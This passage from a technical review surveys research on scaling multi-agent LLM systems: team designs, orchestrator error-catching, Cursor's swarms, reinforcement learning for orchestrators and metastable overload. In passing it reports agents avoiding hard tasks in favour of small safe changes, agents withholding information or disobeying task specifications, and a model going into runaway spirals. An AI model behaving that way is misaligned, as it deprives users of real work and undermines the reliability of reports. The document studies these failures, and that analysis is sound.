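*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of team designs, found that adding agents greatly improved results on one kind of work and greatly worsened them on another. It compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, agents worked separately and the system simply joined their outputs together. In the centralised design, subagents communicated only with an orchestrator. In the decentralised design, agents debated with one another. The hybrid design combined an orchestrator with some direct contact between subagents. The latest version of the study covers 260 configurations, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. Every design had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

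| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Change with an orchestrator (centralised) | Best multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | +80.8% | Centralised, +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | +0.2% | Decentralised, +9.2% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | −1.2% | Decentralised, +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | −3.1% | Hybrid, −2.1% |
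| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | −19.2% | Independent, +1.7% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −50.3% | Hybrid, −39.1% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so +80.8% on Finance Agent means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The worst result, −70.0%, came from independent agents on PlanCraft. The average change across all benchmarks and multi-agent designs was −0.3%.

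The execution logs suggest why the two extremes differ. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. The centralised system assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three separate agents, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. In Finance Agent, one subagent could read news and regulation while another read company filings and a third assessed operations, and none needed the others' results to begin. Most of the billing migration resembles the financial task, because ordinary accounts don't depend on one another. The final switch from the old system to the new one is closer to the PlanCraft task, so there is little reason to divide it among 12 subagents.

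Coordination also took many more turns. In the next table, a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response, and overhead is the percentage increase in turns over a single agent.

| Design | Average turns | Overhead | Error amplification in the logs | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
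| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues argue that under a fixed budget, so many turns leave each agent too little room to reason once a team has more than three or four members. They give an average of 4,800 tokens per trial, which works out to 667 tokens per turn over 7.2 turns and 173 over 27.7. But it is unclear how closely the designs' actual token use matched. The single agent and the centralised design had almost equal success rates, yet the study reports about three times as many successes per token for the single agent, which would be impossible if both had used the same number of tokens.

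The study's formula for team size is also weaker than it looks. It predicts that n agents will take 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724 turns, which gives 157 turns for ten agents, but most of the teams had only three or four. With three agents, the independent design averaged 11.4 turns and the decentralised one 26.1, so the design matters at least as much as the number of agents. In a separate test with up to nine agents, performance with Gemini 2.0 Flash peaked at seven, while the centralised design with Gemini 2.5 Pro showed diminishing returns beyond five. These results are better evidence about team size than the formula, but newer models have long overtaken both Gemini models.

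### What can the scaling study predict?

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 configurations to predict how well a given team would do. In cross-validation, which tests predictions on results left out of the fitting, it explained about 37% of the variation in success (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that used only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached an R² of 0.360, so the detailed measurements of coordination added very little. This may be partly because the researchers measured overhead, error amplification and similar quantities once per design and applied the same values to every benchmark, which left only five values of each to learn from.

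The model did better at ranking designs than at predicting scores. It picked the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice and 54% for a model based on capability alone. That is useful to a developer choosing a design for a familiar kind of task.

The paper's practical rule is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent already succeeds about 45% of the time. On the two benchmarks added in the latest version, the rule held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. Workbench is an exception, because decentralised teams improved on the single agent there even though it succeeded 62.9% of the time. Adding agents below the threshold doesn't always help either, and the centralised design did worse than a single agent on Terminal-Bench. The evidence for the statistical term behind the rule is also only suggestive after the researchers' correction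 for testing many predictors at once.

The estimated extra penalty for coordination on tasks with many tools also shrank as the data grew. Its coefficient was −0.267 in the earlier version, which had 180 configurations, and is −0.096 in the latest version. It is still statistically significant after correcting for the number of predictors, but not after allowing for results from the same benchmark being related.

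### How many errors does an orchestrator catch?

The error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised ones, are estimates of how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the tokens in the execution logs. They don't mean that independent agents made 17.2 times as many mistakes. When Kim and colleagues compared how often tasks failed, multi-agent systems had only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's error rate. Error amplification also did not significantly predict success in their statistical model once they accounted for the other coordination measurements.

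There is still a simple reason to expect an orchestrator to contain errors, because it sees every report before the results are combined. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, puts this into a formula. Suppose n agents work on separate parts, each makes an error with probability p, and one surviving error spoils the result. Without a check, the probability of failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np

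If each agent fails with probability p, a team of n agents fails at most n times as often as a single agent. If the orchestrator catches a share d of the agents' errors before they reach the result, each agent contributes an uncaught error with probability p(1 − d). The team then fails at most n(1 − d) times as often as a single agent. When errors are rare, the orchestrator reduces the team's failure rate by a factor of about 1 / (1 − d).

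Putting the two amplification figures into this formula gives a share of 1 − 4.4 / 17.2, or about 0.74, for the hub, which would mean that the orchestrator catches about three-quarters of its subagents' errors. This number is only an illustration, and Banu warns against reading the figures as estimates of d because they measure something else. One sign is that 17.2 is far above the formula's maximum, which is three or four for a team of three or four agents.

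Overload would probably lower d, because an orchestrator with less time per report and more text in its context should miss more errors. This is an inference, since neither study measured how many errors an orchestrator catches at different loads. Suppose each of the 12 subagents in the migration has a 2% chance of making a serious error in its share of the accounts. With no check, the chance that at least one serious error gets through is 21.5%. That chance falls to 6.1% with d at 0.74, but rises to 14.1% if overload halves d to 0.37.

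An orchestrator can keep up with more subagents by checking their reports less carefully, which complicates the queue calculation. If it skims each report in 10 seconds instead of 20, it can keep up with 29 subagents instead of 14.

### Busy subagents and saved time

Running more subagents at once doesn't necessarily finish the work sooner. *SwarmBench*, from August 2026, measured both parallelism and speedup on 400 samples across eight kinds of task. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at the same time, and the parallelism gain is the time the work would have taken one step at a time divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 had the highest rate, but its gain was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer subagents at once. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with only a moderate rate.

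The benchmark isolates delegation better than most because the orchestrator had to rely on its subagents. It could not use tools or answer the task itself, and the researchers hid part of the task from it. The researchers attribute the differences in time saved to how well the orchestrator arranged the work, especially whether it avoided unnecessary waiting and repetition. A team of 12 can stay busy and still finish late if it waits for one slow subagent or moves the same accounts twice.

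Combining results becomes more work as the team grows, and it was the orchestrators' weakest skill in *SwarmBench*. Scores for this skill dropped most in the two kinds of task that depended on it most: writing long surveys from several papers and filling in tables from web searches. GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator on the web-search tasks, scored only 38.7 out of 100.

A stronger model might manage a larger team, but the evidence conflicts on whether to give the stronger model to the orchestrator or to the subagents. Żywot and colleagues varied the size of both. With reasoning turned on, an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator scored 23.0% on GAIA with 1.7-billion-parameter subagents and 23.6% with 32-billion-parameter subagents. They conclude that the orchestrator limits such systems more than the subagents do. Kim and colleagues found the opposite on web research, where strong subagents under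 a weak orchestrator did better than weak subagents under a strong one in all three model families.

The tasks may explain the difference. A small model may be enough if subagents mostly make simple tool calls. On a hard search, though, a weak subagent can miss evidence that no orchestrator can recover. In a further set of mixed teams, Kim and colleagues found that centralised teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams that used only the stronger model. That favours using a strong model for both roles if the budget allows.

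### Layers of planners

When one orchestrator has too much to read, a developer can put sub-planners between it and the subagents. Suppose 100 subagents each write a 2,000-token report. Together, the reports would fill a 200,000-token context window, leaving no room for the orchestrator's instructions. With ten sub-planners, each reads ten reports, or 20,000 tokens, and writes a 2,000-token summary. The orchestrator at the top, often called the root, then reads only 20,000 tokens. Another layer of sub-planners would allow 1,000 subagents without increasing how much the root reads.

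The queue becomes manageable too. At the rates used earlier, 100 subagents would send one orchestrator 20 reports a minute when it can handle only three. A sub-planner with ten subagents receives two a minute and clears each in 60 seconds on average. If each sub-planner sends the root a summary every five minutes, the root also clears each in about 60 seconds. News from a subagent therefore takes about two minutes to pass through both levels, plus the wait for the next summary.

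But the summaries contain only a tenth of the original text, and with a third layer the root would read 1%. Banu uses a result from information theory, the data processing inequality, to describe the loss. If r is the result the next agent needs and I measures how much one thing reveals about another, then

I(summary; r) ≤ I(sender's full information; r)

The two sides are equal only if the summary keeps everything relevant to r. A good summary can do that, but the sub-planner writing it has to predict what will be relevant while having access only to its own part of the job.

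In the migration, the orchestrator may need to notice a match between two reports. Among 100 reports there are 4,950 pairs, and only 450 (9%) fall within the same group of ten. If the two subagents that both moved the $5,000 credit are in different groups, each sub-planner can truthfully report that its accounts balance, and the root never sees the conflict. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by giving all accounts of one parent company to the same sub-planner. A shared record of finished work would also help.

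### Cursor's recursive planners

Cursor's later browser project used layers on a large scale. As Lin describes it, a root planner was responsible for everything the user had asked for. When it identified a part of the job that could be separated, it created a subplanner with full responsibility for that part, which could create subplanners of its own. Workers picked up the tasks, each with its own copy of the code. The root received no information about whether a task had been taken or by which worker, so it did not have to track individual workers.

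When a worker finished, it wrote a single report on the work done and any concerns, findings and departures from the plan. The system delivered the report to the planner that had requested the task. Workers did not communicate with one another or with other planners. One report per task keeps message traffic low, and the added notes preserve some detail that a bare "finished" would lose. A planner still received reports after it considered its job done, and could then start planning again.

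Most of Cursor's runs peaked at several hundred agents. At its busiest, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) per hour. Cursor had originally sent all work through an integrator, which was meant to check quality and prevent conflicts between workers' changes. The integrator became a bottleneck with hundreds of workers, so Cursor removed it. At that peak rate, a single integrator would have had 3.6 seconds for each commit.

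Removing the integrator also meant accepting some errors. Requiring every commit to be completely correct had slowed the whole system, so Cursor let agents leave small faults for others to fix and recommends a final clean-up before release. Lin says the error rate stayed small and steady but gives no figures. The approach suits software under development, where a broken version harms nobody until it is released. A billing migration could use it on a test copy of the accounts but not on live ones, because a wrong bill may reach the customer before another agent fixes it.

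### Training an orchestrator to delegate

Most of the systems described so far use prompts and surrounding software to make a general model delegate, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model to do so. Its January 2026 announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, gives a maximum of 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps. The company's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* reports 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for Kimi K2.6, released in April, and adds that the agent swarm feature now runs on Kimi K3. In the 300-subagent system, the main agent takes only 15 steps.

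The technical report, also titled *Kimi K2.5* (2026), explains the training. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned a reward more likely. It trained only the orchestrator and kept the subagents fixed. Otherwise it would have been hard to tell whether a failed task was due to bad delegation or bad work, and training both at once could have been unstable. The orchestrator's reward had three parts:

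r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

The first part rewards creating subagents, because an untrained orchestrator tends to do everything through a single agent, a failure called serial collapse. That reward alone would encourage the orchestrator to create many subagents without dividing the task usefully, so the second part rewards subtasks that the subagents finish. The last part rewards success on the task. Moonshot gradually reduced the weights λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end of training only success on the task counted.

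Moonshot also limited the work by its critical steps. In each stage, these are the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest subagent:

Critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t)

Suppose the migration's orchestrator takes one step to start 12 subagents, and each of them takes 30 steps. The total is 361 steps, but only 31 are critical. If the orchestrator divides the accounts unevenly, so that 11 subagents take 20 steps each and one takes 140, the total is still 361 but the critical steps rise to 141. Under this measure, adding subagents helps only if it shortens the longest subagent's work.

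The gains in speed are much smaller than the number of subagents. Moonshot AI reports that large searches need 3 to 4.5 times fewer critical steps than with a single agent. A calculation for the migration shows one reason why large teams stop paying off. Suppose the subagents need 18 minutes per account, or 7,200 minutes of work in all, and report only once, at the end. If the orchestrator spends two minutes briefing each subagent and merging its report, n subagents take about

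7,200 / n + 2n minutes

The job takes 624 minutes with 12 subagents and 240 with 60, which is the minimum. With 300, it takes 624 minutes again, because the subagents finish in 24 minutes but the orchestrator spends 600 on briefings and reports. Moonshot's design reduces the orchestrator's time by having subagents return only their key conclusions, and briefing many subagents in one step reduces it further. Critical steps don't fully measure this time, because a step in which the orchestrator reads 300 reports counts the same as one in which it reads three.

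### What training has not solved

Zhang (2026) warns in a survey of this kind of training, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, that serial collapse can return as the extra rewards fade, which is a reason to reduce them gradually. When all agents share the same reward, the orchestrator may also learn to send nearly everything to one subagent that is slightly better than the others. Zhang found no general fix. In the migration, such an orchestrator might give one subagent 300 of the 400 accounts and leave the other 11 mostly idle, so the team of 12 would be hardly faster than a single agent.

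Team size can also change between training and use. Zhang notes that Kimi went from 100 subagents in K2.5 to 300 in K2.6, and that researchers have hardly studied whether skills learned with one team size carry over to another. Both figures come from Moonshot, which has not published enough detail for others to reproduce the training.

Learning to create more subagents for harder tasks is not enough either. The trained orchestrator in *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) did this and largely matched its teams to the tasks' structure, but it did not always do better than a single agent. Part of the difficulty, Zhang explains, is that a successful run with a subagent doesn't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without it. To find out, a developer would have to run the same task both ways, which takes a lot of compute when each run involves hundreds of agents.

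Researchers have studied the decision to stop even less. Among 84 works collected up to May 2026, Zhang found no method that explicitly trained an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The systems stopped when an outside check confirmed the answer or when they reached a fixed number of steps. The migration's orchestrator, with 391 accounts moved and nine still failing, could not use either rule to decide whether another round was worthwhile.

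## Why can adding agents bring the whole system to a halt?

In a coordination collapse, agents spend most of their effort waiting, conflicting or repairing, so useful output falls. This can happen even when every agent works well on its own and the orchestrator has spare capacity, because agents also share files, records and machines. Cursor encountered this several times while building its web browser, each time for a different reason.

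### Twenty agents and one lock

Cursor's first team of agents had no orchestrator. All agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, as Lin explains in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*. Each agent read the file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. Cursor added a lock to keep two agents from claiming the same task. Only one agent could hold the lock at a time, and agents were supposed to take it before changing the file.

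Agents held the lock for too long or forgot to release it. Some failed while holding it, and others changed the file without it. Even when locking worked correctly, 20 agents produced only as much as two or three and spent most of their time waiting. (In a later account, Lin puts the figure at one to three.)

Cursor then let agents read the file freely and rejected a write only if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This reduced the overhead, but the agents remained confused about how to coordinate. They also avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes, so the work went on for long periods without progress. Lin attributes this to the lack of hierarchy. Separating planners from workers solved most of these problems.

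### Contention and coherency

The Universal Scalability Law, which Gunther sets out in *How to Quantify Scalability*, relates a system's output to its size. Gunther developed it for computers, so applying it to AI agents is an analogy. If C(N) is the output of N agents as a multiple of one agent's output, then

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The α term describes contention, the time agents spend waiting for something they have to share, such as a lock. The β term describes coherency, the delay in bringing separate copies of the same information into agreement. This delay grows roughly with the square of N because any two agents may hold conflicting copies, and N agents form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. *Getting in the Zone for Successful Scalability* (Holtman and Gunther, 2008) lists tasks that need locks under contention alone, but lists tasks that update database records, as the billing migration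 does, under both contention and coherency.

If Cursor's 20 agents produced as much as 2.5 and β was zero, then

20 / (1 + 19α) = 2.5, which gives α = 7/19, or about 0.37

With an α of 0.37, a team of any size could produce at most 1/α, or 2.7, times one agent's output. In the queueing model behind the law, α is also the share of its time that an agent working alone would spend using the shared resource. With this α, that agent would hold the lock 37% of the time, which fits Lin's complaint that agents held it too long.

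Contention alone cannot make output fall. The slope of the curve shows why:

C′(N) = (1 − α − βN²) / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))²

The bottom of the fraction is always positive, so output rises when the top is positive and falls when it is negative. If β is zero, the top is 1 − α, which is never negative because α is at most 1, so an extra agent may add almost nothing but doesn't lower total output. If β is positive, βN² eventually exceeds 1 − α as N grows, and from there each extra agent lowers total output. Output peaks at N = √((1 − α)/β).

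A single measurement can't separate the two effects. Cursor's figure of 2.5 also fits an α of zero and a β of 0.018, but those values would give very different results for other team sizes.

| Agents | Output if contention is the only cause | Output if coherency is the only cause |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 0.5 |

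In the last column, Cursor would have got more work from seven agents than from 20, and 100 agents would have produced less than a single agent. Gunther recommends measuring at least six points before fitting the curve, but Cursor published only one. Lin's description of long waits suggests that contention was the main cause.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tested teams of 10 and 20 agents. With most models, the larger team still completed more tasks in total but worked less efficiently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's efficiency score fell from 99.8% to 73.2%, and o3-mini's from 95.4% to 46.8%.

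### One gate and one typo

Every worker's change had to pass through Cursor's integrator agent, which created a simpler kind of contention. Suppose a worker needs 20 minutes to write a change and the integrator needs one minute to check it. Then α is 1/21, and the team can never produce more than 21 times one worker's output, even with hundreds of workers. Cursor tried changing the integrator's prompts before removing it, and found that workers could already resolve conflicts themselves.

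According to Lin, because every commit had to be perfect, one typo or one changed interface could stop the whole system. Workers left their own tasks to repair it, and many of them tried to fix the same error at once and overwrote one another's work. If 100 agents repair the same typo, at least 99 of the repairs are wasted, and each can conflict with the others. Adding agents therefore increases the wasted and conflicting work as well as the wait.

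Some of the contention came from Git, which records changes to code, and Cargo, which builds Rust programs. Both use shared locks that rarely delay a single developer. With hundreds of agents compiling at once on one machine, the disk also became a bottleneck. Reading the agents' messages would not reveal this kind of problem. A later run divided the code into many self-contained packages, spent far less time compiling and had several times the throughput.

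### The SQLite rebuild

Layers of planners did not prevent collapse either. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that Cursor compared its old swarm with a redesigned one in July 2026. Both swarms had the same models and the same amount of time to write SQLite, a widely used database program, in Rust. They worked from its 835-page manual, without the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded the results on a hidden suite of millions of database queries.

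The difference was largest when Grok 4.5 did both the planning and the work. In the table, a "merge conflict" means that two agents' changes to the same file clashed.

| Grok 4.5 | Old swarm | New swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Commits in the first two hours | 68,000 | About 1,000 |
| Merge conflicts | Over 70,000 before Cursor paused the run | Under 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
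| Code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |
| Score after four hours | None, because Cursor paused the run before two hours | 80% |

The old swarm had more than one conflict per commit, and conflicts were still accelerating when Cursor stopped it. Its most contested file had been worked on by 1,173 agents. Measured by commits alone, this swarm would have looked about 70 times as productive as the new one.

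However, the conflict totals exaggerate how much better the new swarm avoided collisions. If it kept up its early pace, it made about 2,000 commits in four hours, so its conflict rate could have been as high as one for every two commits. The clearer improvement is that it needed far fewer commits to produce a working database.

The old design did not always collapse. Across four combinations of models, the old swarms scored between 11% and 77% after four hours, while the new ones scored between 73% and 85%. With Fable 5 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker, both eventually passed every test, but the old swarm needed 64,305 lines of code and the new one 9,908. Cursor also left GPT-5.6 Sol out of the comparison because it went into runaway spirals and the other models did not. A design that is stable with one model may therefore fail with another.

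Cursor redesigned several parts of the swarm:

- Planners now make design decisions themselves instead of delegating them, and have to ensure that no two parts of the project settle the same question. In the old swarm, planners unaware of each other had built the same component twice.
- Agents record decisions in shared documents, and the code that depends on a decision carries a reference that the compiler checks. If two documents contradict each other, a separate agent merges them.
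- A neutral agent resolves merge conflicts, because workers tended to overwrite the other agent's change or abandon their own. Unlike the old integrator, it steps in only when there is a conflict.
- Workers can flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks new commits to it while another agent splits it up.

Cursor also built its own version control system, which at its peak handles about as many commits per second as the browser project made per hour. That speed can't explain the Grok result, since the new swarm made only about 1,000 commits in two hours. Lin suspects that additional reviewing agents improved quality a lot. But Cursor made all these changes together and reports no repeated runs, so the experiment doesn't show which change prevented the collapse.

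*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of who assigns the work. The researchers gave teams of up to five agents 20 programming subtasks, and either assigned them in advance or let the agents claim them. The median speedup over a single agent was 1.36 with assigned tasks and 0.88 with self-claimed tasks, so the typical self-claiming team was slower than one agent. These teams also had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with four for teams with assigned tasks. Agents wrote to the same file at once, replaced files that teammates had finished, and started tasks before the work they depended on was ready.

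The researchers assigned the tasks themselves, so the faster teams avoided the delays and mistakes an orchestrator could add. But fixed assignments left the slowest agent further behind. In a typical round, it finished 2.64 seconds after the average, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents claimed their own tasks, because free agents could then pick up unfinished work.

### The cost of keeping every agent informed

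Agents would collide less if each knew what the others had done. The simplest way to do this is to send the full shared state to every agent at every step. With n agents, S steps and a shared document of |D| tokens, this uses n × S × |D| tokens. *Token Coherence* (Parakhin, 2026) gives the example of five agents, 50 steps and an 8,192-token plan, which comes to 2,048,000 tokens, most of which repeat unchanged text.

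In the billing migration, suppose the shared record of finished work has 20 tokens per account, and the orchestrator sends the whole record to all 12 subagents each time an account is finished. The total is

12 × 20 × (1 + 2 + … + 400) = 19.2 million tokens

That is almost the entire budget of 20 million tokens, before anyone has moved an account. With 24 subagents, the cost would double.

Parakhin proposes a remedy from computer processors, whose cores also keep their own copies of shared data. A central service tracks which agents have a current copy of each document, and an agent has to obtain exclusive access before changing one. In the version Parakhin recommends, the service tells the other agents that their copies are out of date once the change is saved, but doesn't send them the new text. Each agent fetches it only when it next needs the document. If agents change a document W times,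 this saves at least

1 − (n + W) / S

With four agents, 40 steps and two changes, the method saves at least 85% of the tokens. When Parakhin simulated four agents sharing three documents of 4,096 tokens each, it saved 95.0% when 5% of the agents' actions were changes, and 84.2% when half were.

The simulation used no language model, and it compared results with a wasteful baseline that resends everything at every step. Simply letting copies expire after ten steps saved 70.2% in one scenario. When agents held only references to documents and fetched the text on demand, the recommended version used 341,036 tokens, about 20 times as many as a version that updated every agent's copy immediately. Parakhin also counts no tokens for reading an existing copy, although a language model would have to process that text again at every step while it stays in the context.

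Parakhin's method also becomes less effective as the team grows. Between two and 16 agents, the tokens used by resending everything rose eightfold, from 989,200 to 7,911,000, while those used by Parakhin's method rose 28-fold, from 44,300 to 1,255,200. The method still used far fewer tokens, but its use grew faster because a larger team makes more changes and each change puts more copies out of date. The β term describes this same growth in pairs.

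Exclusive access to a document expires after 30 seconds by default, so that an agent that crashes can't block the document forever. Parakhin found that on slow cloud machines, the limit could run out before the model had finished writing, and the service then discarded a valid change. If the agent has to redo its work, it adds load to a system that is already slow.

### Overload that outlasts its cause

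Feedback of this kind can keep a system overloaded after the original disturbance is over. Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this pattern in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. A metastable failure begins with a trigger, such as a burst of requests or a brief outage, that overloads the system. The overload then creates more work or reduces capacity, which keeps the system overloaded.

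*Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) explains why engineers run systems that can fail like this. A database that can answer 300 requests per second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. This is efficient, but if the cache fails, all 3,000 requests reach the database. If most of them time out before their answers can refill the cache, the overload continues.

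Huang and colleagues found 21 such failures in public incident reports. Engineers' mistakes triggered about 45% of them and load spikes about 35%. Retries, in which software repeats a failed request, sustained more than half. Bronson and colleagues, quoted in Brooker (2021), regard the loop that sustains the failure as the root cause, because many different triggers can lead to the same failure.

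The reminders in the migration can form such a loop. Suppose 36 reports arrive each hour, fewer than the 40 that the orchestrator can confirm at 1.5 minutes each, and every waiting report again costs it a minute per hour in reminders. With b reports waiting, it can confirm

(60 − b) / 1.5 accounts per hour

The orchestrator can confirm more than the 36 reports that arrive each hour only if the backlog is below six. If it is offline for half an hour, 18 reports build up, and reminders about them reduce the number it can confirm to 28 an hour when it returns. The backlog then keeps growing, even though the outage is over and reports arrive no faster than before. Without reminders, the orchestrator could confirm 40 an hour and would clear the backlog in four and a half hours.

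### Which agent failures are metastable?

*Bursts That Outlast Themselves* (Huang and Liu, 2026) demonstrated a metastable failure in a server that runs models for agents. Such a server saves intermediate results for text it has already processed, so it only has to process the new text on an agent's next turn. In the paper's tests, a typical turn took about 0.15 seconds of processing with these results and two seconds without them. Memory for the results is limited, so when too many agents are active, the server discards one agent's results to make room for another's. Turns then take longer, more sessions overlap, and an even smaller share of the saved results they need fits in memory.

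The researchers ran 12 pairs of 90-minute tests. Both runs in a pair received the same sessions at the same times, at about 70% of the server's capacity, but one also received a five-minute burst of extra sessions. In nine pairs, only the run with the burst became slow and stayed slow until the end. In two pairs this happened to both runs, and in one pair it happened to neither. When the researchers turned off result storage, the backlog from a burst shrank again, as it should in an ordinary overload.

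A collapsed server needs about 78 seconds of work per session, so returning to the normal load did not restore it. It can catch up only if fewer than 0.013 sessions (1/78) arrive per second, about a third of the rate it handled easily before. Limiting new sessions restored only one of seven collapsed runs, while pausing sessions already in progress restored all seven within six minutes. This supports the view that recovery depends on breaking the loop. The main tests used artificial sessions on a single graphics processor, so they don't show how often such collapses happen in commercial services.

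*Inside the Trap* (2026) also analyses this collapse, and *Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes another that it classes as metastable, in which clients of an overloaded server retry after every timeout. Retries don't always have this effect. *FailureAtlas* (2026) simulates 100 agents that all retry at the same fixed interval after an outage, using a provider that accepts 15 requests per minute. If the provider keeps serving 15 a minute and can reject the rest without using capacity, all 100 get through in under seven minutes. The overload sustains itself only if rejected attempts also count towards the limit or use up the provider's capacity.

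Cursor's lock and integrator caused contention. They slowed the team while too many agents needed them at once, and a smaller team would have waited less. If an agent fails without releasing a lock, the system stays blocked after the failure, but it isn't overloaded, and releasing the lock is enough to free it.

The rule about perfect commits came closer to a metastable failure. A typo could trigger it, and colliding repairs could create new errors that attracted more repairs. But Lin doesn't report whether the agents kept colliding after one had fixed the original error.

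The old SQLite swarm may also have been in such a loop, with conflicts leading to more commits and those commits to more conflicts. But Lin identifies no trigger, and Cursor paused the run without trying to bring it back to normal. Cursor could have learned more by reducing the number of agents to a level that had worked earlier in the run. If conflicts had kept accelerating, the failure would have been metastable. If they had subsided, the swarm had too many agents for its design.

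## Which faults do orchestrators recover from, and which spread?

An orchestrator can usually recover from a fault that produces an error message if the problem is temporary or there is another way to do the work. It has much more trouble with a wrong answer that looks right, which can pass from agent to agent until it reaches the final result. Researchers have studied this by examining systems that failed on their own and by fault injection, deliberately causing errors to measure how a system responds.

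### Fourteen ways to fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), Cemri, Pan and colleagues introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which groups 14 failure modes into three categories. Many later studies start from it. They built MAST from 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of what a team of agents did. Expert annotators guided the work, and their labels agreed closely (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The accompanying dataset has more than 1,600 labelled traces from seven multi-agent frameworks.

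| Category | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying the role specification; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not recognising when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting away from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against the stated reasoning |
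| Verification | Stopping too early; checking incompletely or not at all; checking incorrectly |

In the billing migration, the customer's $80 credit could become a bill if a subagent doesn't ask about the minus sign and the orchestrator compares the totals incorrectly.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) used MAST to label the runs of its own investigating agents, and incorrect verification showed the largest gap between failed and successful runs. With Gemini 3 Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%, so half of that model's successful runs also contained a bad check, which does little harm when there is no error to miss.

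MAST is less useful for estimating how common each failure is, because the percentages for individual modes have changed between revisions (*Maat*, 2026). MAST also covers only part of the field. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) sorted failures into 65 types and found that 63% of the episodes it collected from GitHub belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST, although MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) notes that the agents in each system behind MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the modes, including loss of conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

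MAST is also of little use for studying collisions between agents, such as the locks and merge conflicts that stalled Cursor's teams. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) searched 600 of MAST's traces for one kind of conflict over shared data and found no examples.

### Failed debates and bug reports

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, October 2026) examined debates, in which several agents answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. From 7,300 runs, the researchers collected 3,211 debates that lasted more than one round and ended with a wrong answer. A language model labelled what had gone wrong, and one debate could have several labels.

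The moderator or hierarchy failed in 1,379 of these debates (42.9%). On the six datasets where the researchers also examined successful debates, this type of failure appeared in 42.5% of failed debates and 12.0% of successful ones. The researchers labelled the two groups with different prompts, so they trust only large gaps, and this gap is large. Adding a supervisor that asked questions and gave guidance made answers flip back and forth less often but did not reduce the overall number of failures.

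First mistakes explained little about which debates failed. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of successful debates, and reasoning errors occurred in 35% of both successful and failed ones. The largest difference was in what Pitre and colleagues call persistent wrong framing, where a group keeps a mistaken view of the problem after a correction. It occurred in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. When the initial majority was wrong, the final answer was wrong about two-thirds of the time.

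These agents ran on open-weight models such as Llama 3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B and debated a shared question instead of dividing a job. A moderator in such a debate has to recognise the best of several answers. The migration's orchestrator has a harder task in one respect, because it normally has only one report for each account and nothing to compare it with.

The other study, *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026), looked at complaints from developers. It started from 22,848 closed issues in 21 projects and kept the 944 that concerned multi-agent systems. Orchestration and execution was the largest category, at 22.0%, followed by memory and state management at 14.7%.

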